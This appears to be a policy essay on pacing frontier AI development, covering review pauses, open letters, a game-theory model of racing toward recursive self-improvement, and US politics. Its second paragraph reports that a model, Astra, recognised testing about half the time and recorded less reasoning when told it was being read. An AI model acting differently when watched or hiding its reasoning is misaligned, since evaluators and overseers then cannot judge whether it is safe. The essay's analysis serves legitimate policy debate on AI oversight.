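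The eleven-day pause was shorter than even the two-week review suggested earlier for a small step with tests ready. It was meant to allow time to improve the containment of AI systems, and it was long enough for that, but not for finding out whether a new generation was scheming. All of these pauses were prompted by incidents rather than by the arrival of more capable models, so a generation that caused no visible trouble would not have led to one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

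More time also doesn't help if the review is inconclusive. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the tests of OpenAI's Astra model. About half the time, Astra recognised that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

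Governments can also impose delays. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Delaying a release doesn't create a checkpoint, because the company can still use the model internally. Elon Musk's response to calls for a slowdown would also leave internal use untouched. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

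### Calls for a slower pace

Before any of these pauses began, employees of the leading companies asked for a way to slow down. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in late July with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They believe those tools don't yet exist. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking to prepare for coordination and are not demanding a change of pace now.

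Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, whereas today's provide many examples.

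In the accelerating takeoff, one extra year would allow six reviews of just over three months each, and two extra years would allow reviews of about five months. Either would be a large improvement on eight days. But Amodei wants the extra time to come before models become critically capable, so some of it might be used up before the first of the six steps. His essay also states that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. On Lifland's estimate, Amodei's November proposal, at 60 to 90 days, would add only two to five months.

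Lifland thinks even two years would not be enough, because people are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. No American lead is that long, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both think speed is dangerous, but they disagree about how soon alignment research would succeed, and no experience so far can settle that question.

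### A game between rivals

Each company would find it easier to wait if the others did too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) argues that everybody may need to slow down, but no single company can risk doing it alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

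Conitzer tested whether the comparison holds with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. It also causes expected damage $d$, which hurts both players equally. If the damage from two projects adds up, a player's payoffs are:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
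| Player starts | $1-2d$ | $1-d$ |
| Player holds back | $-d$ | $0$ |

Starting changes a player's payoff by $1-d$, whatever the rival does. If $d$ is below a half, both players start and both gain. If $d$ is between a half and 1, both still start but end up worse off than if neither had, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $d$ is above 1, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither has a reason to start.

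Two projects may not be twice as dangerous as one, however. If self-improving AI either always destroys humanity or never does, a second project adds no risk. The payoff when both start is then $1-d$, and the results change:

| Damage $d$ | If the damage adds up | If a second project adds none |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| ¾ | Both start and lose (prisoner's dilemma) | Both start and gain |
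| 1½ | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

The last cell is the most worrying. Neither player would start alone, but a player that expects the other to start faces the danger anyway, so it might as well start too and get the benefits. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing more by doing the same. He suspects that people could end up in this situation by habit, as the tenants might if they used to light tiny candles safely and now can only get large ones.

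Conitzer thinks the truth lies between the two extremes. If a second project added half as much damage as the first, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for $d$ between two-thirds and 1, and a stag hunt for $d$ between 1 and 2.

The difference matters for checkpoints because skipping a review is a choice similar to starting. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by cheating even if it's sure its rival is waiting, so an agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, a company that can see its rival waiting wants to wait too, so reliable information may be enough. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, could provide that information. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has said it will do the same.

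The game assumes that both players agree about the danger, which they don't. A player who estimates $d$ at a quarter will start no matter how much its rival reveals. Company policies can make this worse. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one company's low estimate of the danger can set the standard for everyone.

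### The case against broad limits

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI and stresses that his views are his own, thinks the debate confuses two kinds of recursion. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he uses *weak recursion* for cases where a technology is an important input to better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron. In *strong recursion*, which he believes has never happened, a technology plans and builds its successor by itself. He wants laws to keep people in practical control of AI development and calls handing it over to AI a bad idea, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion at Anthropic or OpenAI. METR measured faster progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did most of the specifying.

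In Ball's view, weak recursion is a reason for embedded evaluators, incident reports, strong security and audits, but not for banning the use of AI to improve AI. Better AI could bring advances in medicine and materials, and safety research relies on increasingly capable models. This is a good argument against a ban, but it is less persuasive against a waiting period, when older models could still do research and safety work. His distinction between weak and strong recursion also gives reviewers no obvious moment to act, because a company could hand one more task to AI with each generation without ever making a single decision to give up control. A rule that took effect only once strong recursion was evident would miss the earlier checkpoints.

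Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a position between Ball and Lifland in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, companies would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The group is not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, but it recommends preparing now because slowing down won't be an option otherwise.

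President Donald Trump opposes any slowdown. He fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In terms of Conitzer's game, Trump is arguing that an American delay would leave the danger in place and give the benefits to China. That is a serious objection to a long delay by one country, but it applies much less to reviews that use up three months of a six-month lead.

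Congress would find it hard to act against the president's wishes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin thinks this would be hard to achieve at today's level of concern, although four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. That would make a lead over China easier to keep, which would leave more time for reviews.
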